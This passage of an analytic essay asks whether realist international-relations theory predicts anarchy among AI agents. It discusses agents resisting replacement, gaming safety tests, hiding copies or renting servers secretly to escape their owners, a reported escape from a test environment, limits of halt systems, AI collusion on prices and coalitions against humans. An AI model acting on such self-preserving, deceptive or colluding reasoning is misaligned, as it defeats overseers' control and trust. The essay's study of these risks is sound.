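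The other problem is that selection also takes place inside states. Waltz assumed that traits would spread if they helped the state, but those traits can harm the people who have to adopt them. Nationalism made states stronger in war, as revolutionary France showed. It also threatened the legitimacy of Europe's ruling dynasties, so monarchs kept nationalists from power. It became common only once governments learned to use it to their advantage. Similarly, a firm would benefit from employees who worked long hours for low pay and never left for a competitor, but employees often do better by looking after their own interests.

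Biologists call this multilevel selection, and its outcome depends on which level has the stronger effect. Suppose that two companies run 100 AI agents each, and that 20 of the first company's agents and 80 of the second's resist replacement. Resistant agents are a nuisance to remove, so over a year their share rises inside both companies, from 20% to 24% and from 80% to 84%. But customers dislike them, so the first company grows to 200 agents and the second shrinks to 50. Resistant agents now number 90 out of 250, so their overall share has fallen from 50% to 36%.

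With these invented numbers, competition inside the companies makes resistance to replacement more common, while competition between the companies makes it less common. If customers could not tell the difference, only the first effect would remain. Even if customers notice, resistance is becoming more common inside the successful company, so the protection would last only while customers had a better company to switch to.

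Rendall also gives a reason to doubt that the most competitive design always wins. Firms owned and managed by their workers appear to prioritise keeping jobs over maximising profit, yet many survive for decades alongside ordinary firms. They are rare mainly because few people start them. One explanation for their survival is that workers who share in the earnings are more productive, which makes up for the lost profit. Rendall thinks democracies have a similar advantage over more aggressive states. A company that builds safer agents could likewise survive if safety brought it some other benefit, such as customers trusting it with more important work.

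### Breeding dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems evolve in some sense, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Developers decide which models to build on and can select for the traits they want, whereas no one decides which gazelles escape a lion. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this to domesticating animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he thinks developers could do much the same with AI, even in a highly competitive race.

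In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whatever they are made of. He considers it a stronger basis for concern than instrumental convergence, which depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. He disagrees with Hendrycks about whether AI development resembles life in the wild or on a farm.

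Domestication works best on traits the breeder can see. A dog that bites is easy to identify, but an AI system might behave well only while its developers are watching. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that reduced emissions during official tests, so regulators who meant to favour clean cars ended up favouring cars that passed the test. If developers keep the models that do well in safety tests, they will keep the safe ones along with any that have learned to recognise a test.

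Breeders also have to want the right traits. People have bred guard dogs and fighting dogs as well as friendly ones, and a guard dog can be perfectly obedient to its owner. If rival governments wanted agents that attacked each other's agents, successful domestication would produce them. The comparison with dogs is therefore a reason to expect agents to obey their principals, but not a reason to expect them to be peaceful towards each other.

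Hendrycks's argument also leaves open how agents would treat one another. He warns that evolution could leave AI systems locked in perpetual conflict, but he also thinks they might return each other's favours and help others of their own kind, while people had too little to offer to be included. Agents that are selfish towards people could behave in either way. To show that competition between companies leads to anarchy among agents, Hendrycks would need a further premise about whether agents that fight other agents spread faster than those that cooperate with them.

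### Less testing and less supervision

Competition can also make agents more dangerous simply by leaving less time to find their faults. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short planned safety tests. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but its description fits Brundage's observation that outside testers were getting less time.

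*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives more specific examples: safety evaluations that came after the models' release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI. It attributes the problem partly to the position of AI start-ups, which have to worry about survival as well as market share despite their high valuations, and so have even less reason to spend money on preventing rare disasters. These examples show that companies neglected some precautions, but not how much of the neglect was due to competition. A company without rivals might also have disbanded the team, to save money or because its managers disagreed about research.

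Many experts take the link seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 specialists. One comment was that market forces will push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is likely. Another was that competition is a major reason AI systems tell users whatever they want to hear, since flattery keeps people talking. If so, competition between companies has already affected how AI behaves, although this flattery endangers users rather than other chatbots.

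The same study includes reasons for optimism. Developers want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because it would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. One suggestion is for developers to set up a jointly owned insurance company that would set minimum standards and check that its members met them.

Experiments can separate competition from other influences more cleanly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. Falling behind led to unsafe choices, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts. But the experiment was a simplified game, and a company's decision to release an AI model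 involves managers, lawyers, investors and engineers who may disagree.

Competition does not always reduce safety, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, and its effects have to be established in each setting. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may test more thoroughly because a competitor does. This depends on whether customers and regulators can recognise a safer product. Otherwise, careful companies pay for testing and get little in return. Dafoe adds that when the risks are hard to measure, each developer may come to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and may respond to their supposed recklessness by taking more risks itself.

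When builders rush their tests, more of the agents that people use can be faulty, even if the models themselves are no worse. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a hidden fault. A long series of tests catches 8 of them, so 2 of the 92 models that pass are faulty, or about 2%. A short series catches only 4, so 6 of the 96 that pass are faulty, or about 6%, which is nearly three times the rate with longer tests.

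Competition can also weaken supervision after release. Hendrycks expects companies to check an agent's work carefully at first. After months without a serious error, the checks will seem like a waste of time, especially if competitors have dropped theirs, and companies will give their agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and authority over other agents. This would bring practice closer to the full delegation that Sourbut and colleagues assume, in which people accept whatever their agents decide.

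A fault that would have been minor under supervision could then do much more damage. But the builders' haste does not determine what the fault is. A company that skips a month of tests is more likely to miss an agent's tendency to attack other agents, to collude with them, or to delete customers' files by mistake.

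## Do the premises about the setting hold for AI agents?

Builders who rush can produce more faulty agents, but their haste doesn't determine how agents treat one another. Realism could explain that by the agents' own situation, if that situation is enough like that of states. Mearsheimer's premises about the setting are that no authority stands above the actors and that they can hurt one another. Waltz adds that the actors are few and large, and that they do much the same things.

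### Authority that restrains and authority that protects

When realists say that no authority stands above states, they mean that nobody can reliably stop a state from doing what it wants and that nobody has to come to its aid. Citizens have both kinds of authority above them, since the government that can put them in prison also sends the police when someone breaks into their house. States have neither, so realists have had little need to separate the two, but AI agents can have one without the other.

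A company that runs an agent can change its instructions, cut off its money or delete it, but has no obligations to it. Salib and Goldstein point out that the agent is legally its owner's property. It therefore has about as much protection as a racehorse, which the police will try to recover if it is stolen but which its owner is free to sell.

| Actor | Can an authority restrain it? | Does an authority owe it protection? |
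| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen | Yes | Yes |
| State | No | No |
| AI agent run by a company | Yes | No, though its owner may choose to protect it |

OpenAI's present practice is an example of restraint. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and output also stops if the system breaks down. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so the system does not help against misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

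Restraint can also fail outright. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. By August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website (2026). The bill's name suggests that it would restrain AI agents further without protecting them.

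An agent in this position has the same reason to arm itself as a state does, but lacks a state's freedom to do so. Suppose it wants to keep running and faces a 10% chance that a rival agent will destroy it. Secretly renting spare servers would cut that chance to 4%, but its owner will delete it if the owner finds out. If the agent does nothing, it has a 90% chance of surviving. If it rents the servers, its chance is 96% multiplied by the chance that the owner doesn't notice, so renting makes it less safe if the owner catches more than one attempt in sixteen.

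The calculation changes if the danger comes from the owner. Suppose the owner is 90% likely to replace the agent next month. Hiding a copy would then raise the agent's chance of surviving from 10% to 50%, even if the owner had a 50% chance of finding the copy. Salib and Goldstein describe this conflict between agents and people, and it does not depend on anarchy among agents.

Restraining one agent also protects the others. Citizens are safe partly because the police restrain their neighbours, and an agent gets the same benefit if the owners of other agents stop them from attacking it. A company can keep its own agents from fighting. Two companies in the same country can sue each other over the damage their agents do. But owners in hostile states have no common court, and they may have ordered the attacks themselves.

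Hendrycks's four cases of agents without a protector look less alike when restraint is considered too:

| The agent's situation | Who could restrain it | Who might protect it | Does self-help reasoning follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the control of any company or government | Police, cloud companies and anyone else who can find it | Nobody | Yes, but its position is closer to a fugitive's than a state's |
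| Taking part in crime | The criminals who run it, and the police if they find it | The criminals, while it is useful to them | Yes, if it can escape the control of both |
| Surroundings become unstable | A new owner or the government, if either still functions | The same | Only while nobody has taken over |
| Advising leaders or helping to run a military | The government it serves | The same government, which needs it | For the state, yes. For the agent, not while the government controls it |

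An escaped agent would be safer acting like a fugitive than like a state. A state can parade its missiles to discourage an attack, but an escaped agent that displayed its strength would attract police forces and security companies able to remove it, so it would do better to stay small and hide. Realism predicts an open contest for power only if the agent is already too strong for governments to remove.

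The premise about authority therefore fails for an agent whose owner can watch and stop it, even though nobody owes that agent protection. It holds for agents that nobody can restrain or protect, but such agents would exist only if they escaped in a way governments could not reverse, or if governments collapsed.

### Anarchy as a matter of degree

Some scholars think that dividing politics into anarchy and government is too crude even for states. Milner (1991), in *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, argues that domestic and international politics both contain hierarchy, to different degrees. A government fighting a civil war, for example, may have less control over its own provinces than a great power has over a small ally. She also thinks the emphasis on anarchy hides how much states depend on one another's choices. States can depend on one another in this way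 under anarchy, even when their interests differ.

Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, looked for signs of hierarchy among states in their defence spending. He measured how subordinate states were to others in security and economic matters across a large number of countries. States in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence, as a share of their economies, than other states did. Lake concludes that they appear to trade some of their sovereignty for protection. This comparison does not rule out other explanations, since a state with a powerful patron might also be in a safer region.

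Lake accepts that the international system as a whole is anarchic, but he calls it a "fallacy of division" to infer that every relationship within it is anarchic too. Inferring that a large orchestra must have large players would be the same mistake.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI agents. Even if no authority governs all agents, two of them may trade on a marketplace that holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The marketplace enforces their agreement, but it would do nothing if one agent hacked the other. A third agent, run by a hostile foreign government, might have no such arrangement with either of them. An agent with a dependable protector might also spend less on its own security, as Lake's states do, but only if agents respond to protection as governments do.

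In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Alexander Wendt (1992) disputes a more basic claim, that anarchy makes states compete at all. He accepts that states now live by self-help, but argues that they came to do so through their dealings with one another. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are in a similar position relative to the United States, because the countries regard each other differently.

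Wendt describes a range of security systems that could exist without a world government. In a competitive system, each state treats another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states look after themselves and care little how well others do. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all, so no state has to rely on self-help. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he distinguishes three "cultures of anarchy", in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends.

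Fiammenghi (2018), also titled *Anarchy is what states make of it*, defends Waltz. On his reading, Waltz claimed that competition would continue unless all or almost all states became permanently peaceful, and never assumed that all states were selfish. States that are not peaceful can push even a peaceful one into doing things it dislikes, such as allying with a government whose ideology it detests. Fiammenghi thinks it is logically possible but very unlikely that every state in a system would hold the same norms, and he finds no evidence that this has happened. Wendt himself accepts that a predatory state would force others to respond.

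Fiammenghi's reply could be much stronger or much weaker for AI agents than it is for states. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being predatory. If their characters are independent, there is a 90% chance that ten agents will all be peaceful, but almost no chance that a thousand will. If the thousand are instead copies of one model and share its character, there is a 99% chance that they will all be peaceful and a 1% chance that they will all be predatory. Agents that run on the same model but have different instructions would probably fall in between. So the uniformity that Fiammenghi finds so unlikely among states could be common among AI agents. Developers can also try to shape how agents regard one another before they meet, which nobody could do for states.

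Anarchy therefore exists only among particular pairs or groups of AI agents. Among those agents, it leads to competition only if some are predatory or the others have reason to fear that they are.

### What agents could do to one another

AI agents can harm each other, for example by breaking into a server and deleting what runs on it. But it also matters how suddenly actors can destroy one another, and whether the weak can destroy the strong. Realists often borrow Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government, but Hobbes did not think anarchy was equally bad for everyone.

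In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people with no power above them would be in a war of all against all, with no industry or trade and a constant fear of violent death. He gives kings as an example, since they keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. But he adds that kings in this way uphold "the industry of their subjects", so their rivalry does not cause the misery that individuals suffer when they have no power above them.

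Hedley Bull developed the point in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), as an objection to reasoning from persons to states. A person has to sleep, falls ill and can die from a single blow, while a state can post guards in shifts and has usually taken a long campaign to conquer. People are also roughly equal in their vulnerability, and states are not. Hobbes thought that the weakest person could kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others, but Luxembourg has no comparable way to destroy Germany. Bull concluded that states can tolerate anarchy to a degree that individuals cannot. He saw that nuclear weapons might change this, because they could destroy a state in one blow and, if they spread, might let small states destroy large ones.

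A single running copy of an AI agent is even more vulnerable than a sleeping person, because anyone with the right password can delete it instantly. But an agent may have copies elsewhere, and if it counts their survival as its own, it may be harder to destroy than a state.

Copies protect an agent less if one attack can reach them all. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each copy. If an agent has ten copies on separate systems and the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1%, but if one stolen password opens all ten systems, it is still 50%. A company could also shut down the copies on its own servers. A thousand copies of a model on OpenAI's research servers would all be within reach of the same central halt system.

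Copies also affect whether an agent has a reason to strike first. A surviving copy could retaliate, as nuclear-armed submarines could after a surprise attack on a state, and that possibility might deter an attacker. Two agents with one copy each would have no such deterrent, so if each could delete the other without warning, both would have a reason to strike first.

Whether a weak agent could destroy a strong one depends on computer security. If the weak agent needs to find only one flaw in the strong agent's defences, the two are about as equal as people are in Hobbes's account. If the strong agent can use its extra computing power to find and repair its own flaws first, they are unequal, more like Luxembourg and Germany.

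Hobbes thought that anarchy among kings was bearable because the kings' defences let their subjects work safely. A single agent has no subjects, so this reason does not apply to it. Anarchy might therefore be much worse for agents that are as exposed as people than it is for states. But such agents might also leave it sooner. In Hobbes's argument, people submit to a sovereign because life without one is intolerable, while states have gone without a world government for centuries. Agents that could delete each other at any moment would have the same reason as Hobbes's people to accept an authority, which could be a human government or an enforcer that they built themselves, like the one in AI Futures' scenario.

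The premise that actors can hurt one another carries over easily to AI agents. A long-lasting anarchy like the one among states is less certain, but would be more likely if agents had well-separated copies and defences that weaker agents could not break.

### Number and likeness

Waltz's theory is mainly about the great powers, and there have never been many of them. He compared them to large firms in an industry with few competitors. Such firms watch one another closely, whereas a wheat farmer has little reason to worry about any one of thousands of other wheat farmers.

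There could be far more AI agents than great powers. Five great powers form only ten pairs, so each government can study every rival, but a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. Large numbers also weaken the concern with relative power. In the earlier example, a state might refuse a deal worth 10 to it because its partner would gain 15. With a hundred actors, refusing would also mean giving up a gain of 10 relative to each of the 98 outside the deal.

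But if all the agents built on one company's model acted as a single unit, there might be only a handful of very large units, and the comparison with great powers would be much closer.

Waltz also treats states as alike in what they do. In Wendt's summary, Waltz defines a political structure by how it is ordered, how its units differ in function, and how capabilities are distributed among them. Waltz drops the second criterion for states because each one, rich or poor, raises taxes, keeps order and defends its territory.

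AI agents often have much narrower jobs than states do. One may write software, another check invoices and a third guard the servers that both use. These agents relate to each other more like a baker and a locksmith in the same town than like two states. The agent that writes software can't realistically fight the one that guards its server, and may gain nothing from trying.

Waltz could answer that specialised agents are evidence that an authority is still at work, and that agents that lost it would try to become self-sufficient. He thought that people and firms can specialise because a government makes it safe for them to depend on one another, while states in anarchy try to avoid such dependence because a supplier might cut them off. Agents might become self-sufficient faster than a country could build its own aircraft industry. Two agents with different jobs may run on the same general-purpose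 model and differ only in their instructions and the tools they can use, so either could take over the other's work once it had the tools.

Becoming independent of people would be harder. An AI agent needs electricity, cooling, new chips and repairs, and people still do much of the work of providing these. A state also depends on people, but they are its own citizens, and it governs the territory where they work. Two agents fighting over a datacentre would both rely on technicians who could unplug them. As long as that is true, some people will be able to restrain agents, even agents that no company or government officially controls. An agent could make itself harder to unplug by moving between datacentres, or by persuading or paying people to help it, but it would still need people to keep the machines running.

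Most AI agents today therefore don't fit Waltz's picture of a few large units that all perform the same functions. They would fit it much better if each large developer's agents acted as one, could take on any task they needed to, and controlled enough machinery to keep themselves running without human help.

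## Do the premises about the actors hold for AI agents?

Realism also makes claims about the actors themselves. In Mearsheimer's version, they put survival first, cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and act rationally. All three claims assume we can tell what counts as one actor, which is much harder for an AI model with a thousand copies running than for France.

### Does survival come first?

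Mearsheimer argues that states rank survival first because a conquered state can't pursue its other aims. Critics who draw on economics reply that this makes survival important, but doesn't justify sacrificing every other aim for it. A government that buys more tanks has less to spend on schools, and each extra tank adds less safety than the one before. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that Mearsheimer's conclusions depend on an unstated assumption that great powers value security much more than Waltz supposed. A state that wanted only to survive might also avoid bidding for hegemony. Of the five bids Mearsheimer discusses, only the American one succeeded, while those by Napoleonic France, imperial Japan and Germany (twice) failed.

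It is also unclear whose survival matters. James Fearon pointed out that a firm may gain by merging into a larger one, and so could a badly run country. Many North Koreans would probably live better if South Korea absorbed their state. Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato answer that firms exist to make money, while political entities "exist in order to exist". But leaders make a state's decisions, and some have kept power by depending on a foreign protector, as the communist rulers of Eastern Europe did during the Cold War. Most states want to survive, but the claim that they put survival above everything else is too strong, except perhaps when an invasion looks likely.

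The main reason to expect AI agents to protect themselves is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means, such as staying in existence. Tarsney (2025) expresses this mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. An agent with a larger set has more power.

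Suppose a forest has a 50% chance of burning down if a certain agent is deleted. If the agent survives, it can leave the chance of a fire at 50%, raise it to 60% or lower it to 40%. Surviving therefore helps the agent whether it wants the forest to burn or to be saved. Tarsney proves that when one set of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) contains all of another set and others as well, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the larger set. Surviving usually gives an agent the larger set, as long as it could do nothing and leave the world as it would have been without it.

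Most choices are harder to rank, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power for both goals. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

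Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use in a complex world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Agent anarchy would be such a world, which weakens the case for using instrumental convergence to support the realist argument. But realism starts from a desire to survive, not a desire for power, and survival is one of the goals that Tarsney's proofs support best.

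Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends will accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each friend has complete power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Realists would add that fear can also make actors compete for power, even when their goals are compatible.

A well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) supports the claim that agents will resist being shut down. In a much simplified version, an agent can end up in one of four states, including being switched off. If the agent's preference ranking of the four states is random, being switched off ranks first only one time in four, so the agent does better by staying on under most goals.

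The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counting predicts anything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states and there were three others, the same count would suggest that 97% of goals favour going in. If that predicted behaviour, people could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible agent might instead notice that the 97 states are much the same, but in that case counting states is not a good way to predict what it will do.

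His other main objection is that an agent's goals are not drawn at random. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but most passers-by are still unlikely to harm her. Developers also have some influence over which goals an agent learns. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, complained that the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgement, when the question is what will happen given the judgement they do use.

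Thorstad also argues that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do great harm to others to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes in a 2026 paper that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to show that AI agents would try to disempower humanity, though he does not claim that every possible defence must fail.

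Some of this criticism matters less to the argument about anarchy among agents than to the argument that AI endangers humanity. Thorstad objects that Turner's theorem is about avoiding shutdown and not about taking power from people, but avoiding shutdown is close to the premise that realism needs. His point that self-protection uses resources an agent needs for its other goals still applies fully. Suppose an agent working on a long mathematical project faces a 1% chance that a rival will destroy it, and guarding against the rival would take 5% of its computing power. An agent that put survival first would guard against the rival, but one that valued survival only for the sake of the mathematics would not, because it would give up 5% of its results to avoid a 1% chance of losing them. If another agent would finish the project anyway, survival would be worth even less to it.

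In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the strength of instrumental convergence is still under investigation, but argue that hostile conditions would increase it. If people constantly replaced AI systems and frustrated their goals, a system would have more reason to protect itself. In tests, some models have already tried to avoid being shut down or replaced.

An agent with long-term goals therefore has some reason to stay in existence, and more reason when it is in danger. This is weaker than Mearsheimer's premise that states put survival first. Showing that an agent would do the same would require evidence about its training or about selection for self-preservation.

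### What counts as one AI agent?

France has had kings, emperors and five republics, but for most purposes it has remained one state, with a government that can sign a treaty on behalf of the whole country. An AI agent has no equally obvious boundary. Suppose a company has a thousand copies of a model running and plans to replace it with a new version next month. Realism gives a different forecast depending on which thing the theory treats as the actor:

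| What counts as one agent | What would end it | Its possible rivals | What realism would predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A running copy | Someone closes it | Every other copy, including those of the same model | A great many small conflicts, most of them short |
| The weights | Someone deletes every stored file | Other models | Little conflict if the company keeps old weights in storage |
| A team of copies with one task | The project ends | Teams with conflicting tasks, even on the same model | Conflict that depends on what the principals have asked for |
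| A product line | The company abandons it | Other companies' product lines | A few large rivals, with new versions as heirs and not enemies |

Replacing a model next month would end its thousand running copies. Its weights might be archived, and the product line would continue with a new model, much as a state continues after a change of government.

Which row is right depends on what the AI system's goals refer to and whether its parts can act together, so no definition can settle it. A copy that is willing to stop running as long as its team succeeds should not count as an actor whose survival is at stake.

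Experiments can show when copies behave as one team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, that received the same instructions and a shared forum. Their task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code found 21, though they processed only about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections, and inside them the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

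Copies can thus divide work for a single principal. But this does not test the kind of rivalry found between hostile states, because all 45 agents had the same task, none lost anything when another succeeded, and none had a reason to fear the rest.

In a later and more relevant part of the study, Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several models. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers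 gave up their assignments.

These copies had the same weights but behaved as three actors because their instructions conflicted. Copies of a model act as one actor only if they have the same instructions. The experiment resembles a security dilemma because each agent mistook the others' ordinary work for hostility. But it was not anarchy, because the agents could ask a person to intervene, and many did. They were also defending their assignments rather than their own existence.

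Agents with conflicting interests did not always fight, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

Realists can usually treat a state as the same unit from one year to the next, even when its policy changes. With AI agents, new instructions may be enough to split one unit into three, so anyone forecasting conflict has to specify both which model the agents run on and what tasks they have been given.

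### Could agents coordinate without an authority?

Separate agents might also become a single unit. Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people do, for example by merging. If two agents' goals are utility functions, which score every outcome, they could combine the functions and hand everything to one agent that pursues the combined goals.

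Suppose one agent wants factories and another wants telescopes. Building only factories scores 10 for the first and 0 for the second, and building only telescopes does the reverse. A mixture scores 7 for each. An agent that gave equal weight to both scores would choose the mixture, because it totals 14 instead of 10. As with the joint successor in *AI 2027*, neither original agent would then have to rely on the other's promises.

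Dai was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared a future among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to obey the law and respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, let alone the same law. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, gives a related reason. People value law partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

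Merging would be harder than the example suggests. Each agent would need to be sure of the other's real utility function, and a language model does not contain one in readable form. Dai also points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not. If merging is an advantage, the agents that people control best would be the least able to benefit from it.

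Another reply, from the same online debate, is that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Present AI systems cannot merge. If they get better at coordinating gradually, control should gather in fewer and fewer agents, and people could notice this and respond before a single agent had formed. Even powerful parties usually lose less by using the law than by fighting, so a group that coordinates unusually well might still obey it. Critics answer that gradual improvement could still end with advanced AIs acting as one agent. People would have some warning, but how much would depend on how fast coordination improved and whether anyone was measuring it.

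Agents could leave people out of their agreements without merging. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* criticises the hope that people could play misaligned AIs off against each other. It compares people to a tribe that offers its help to one of two rival colonial powers. The powers hate each other, but they meet often and understand each other's hints, while the tribe gets only an occasional audience. Between audiences, the other power can learn of the tribe's offer and make its rival a better one. Likewise, AIs with opposing goals might reach agreements simply because they could negotiate faster and more precisely than people.

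One reader objected that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some indigenous peoples did better than others depending on which power they sided with. AIs whose goals partly match people's might also form a coalition with them. Easy communication makes a bargain between AIs more likely, but it does not determine who will be included.

Cappelen and colleagues show why it matters to people whether AIs bargain or fight. Suppose any powerful AI has a 30% chance of being aligned with people. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain to split resources in proportion to their numbers, the aligned ones will get about 30%, which should be enough for people to live on. If the AIs fight instead, people may not survive, even if some of the AIs are aligned with them.

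States cannot merge their goals, and few would willingly give up their sovereignty. AI agents may one day be able to do both, and could then end the conditions that realism describes. Until they can, they have to rely on promises, which are more useful when the other side can check them.

### Can agents know one another's intentions?

Mearsheimer's premise is that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. This is hard to dispute, but critics point out that states can still know something about those intentions. Governments learn about each other from past behaviour, spies and personal contact. Mearsheimer himself says that rational states consider what other states want, which would be pointless if they couldn't find out anything about it. Uncertainty alone would justify caution, but not necessarily a race for power. The political scientist Shiping Tang argues that the theory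 depends mainly on an extra assumption, that states must expect the worst.

Unlike states, AI agents might be able to reduce their uncertainty by reading each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could produce cooperation even between two players who meet only once. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, both defect.

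In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. One possible program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. A player that submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. It needs no court or police force, because each program carries out the punishment itself.

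Requiring an exact match is fragile, since an extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops programs that can cooperate without being identical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains one such program, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it doesn't find one. When two of these programs meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circle. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Both programs are built to cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists, so such a proof does exist, and they find it if they are allowed to search long enough.

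All of this depends on seeing the program that will make the decision. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the possible stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. An agent could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. With the payoffs above, this earns 5 if the switch goes unnoticed and 1 if the other player detects it and defects too. Honest cooperation earns 3, so it is the better choice only if the chance of detection is at least one half. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

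Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other. Models instructed to deceive their opponents did not do substantially better than those opponents.

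But an AI agent's behaviour comes from a neural network with billions of numbers, not from a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast these "opaque neural weights" with readable code. Two agents could each hand a particular decision to a short program that both could read, but they would then need some assurance that neither would overrule its program or do harm in a way the program did not cover.

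A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model also will not let a competitor's agent inspect the weights, because the competitor could copy them. Other agents can question the model, as any customer can, but its answers do not show how it would behave in a situation they have not tried. Even an agent that could inspect the weights would not see the model's private instructions. Anthropic's three copies had identical weights and still misjudged one another, because none knew what the others had been told to do.

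Competition between builders can therefore keep their agents uncertain about each other, even if the agents would prefer to be open. Two governments that signed a treaty on AI could let a trusted inspector examine both sides' models, which might reassure both the governments and the agents. For now, the premise of uncertainty holds for agents from different builders. Their uncertainty is less permanent than that of states, because it depends partly on commercial secrecy and partly on a technical problem that researchers may solve.

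### Do agents act rationally?

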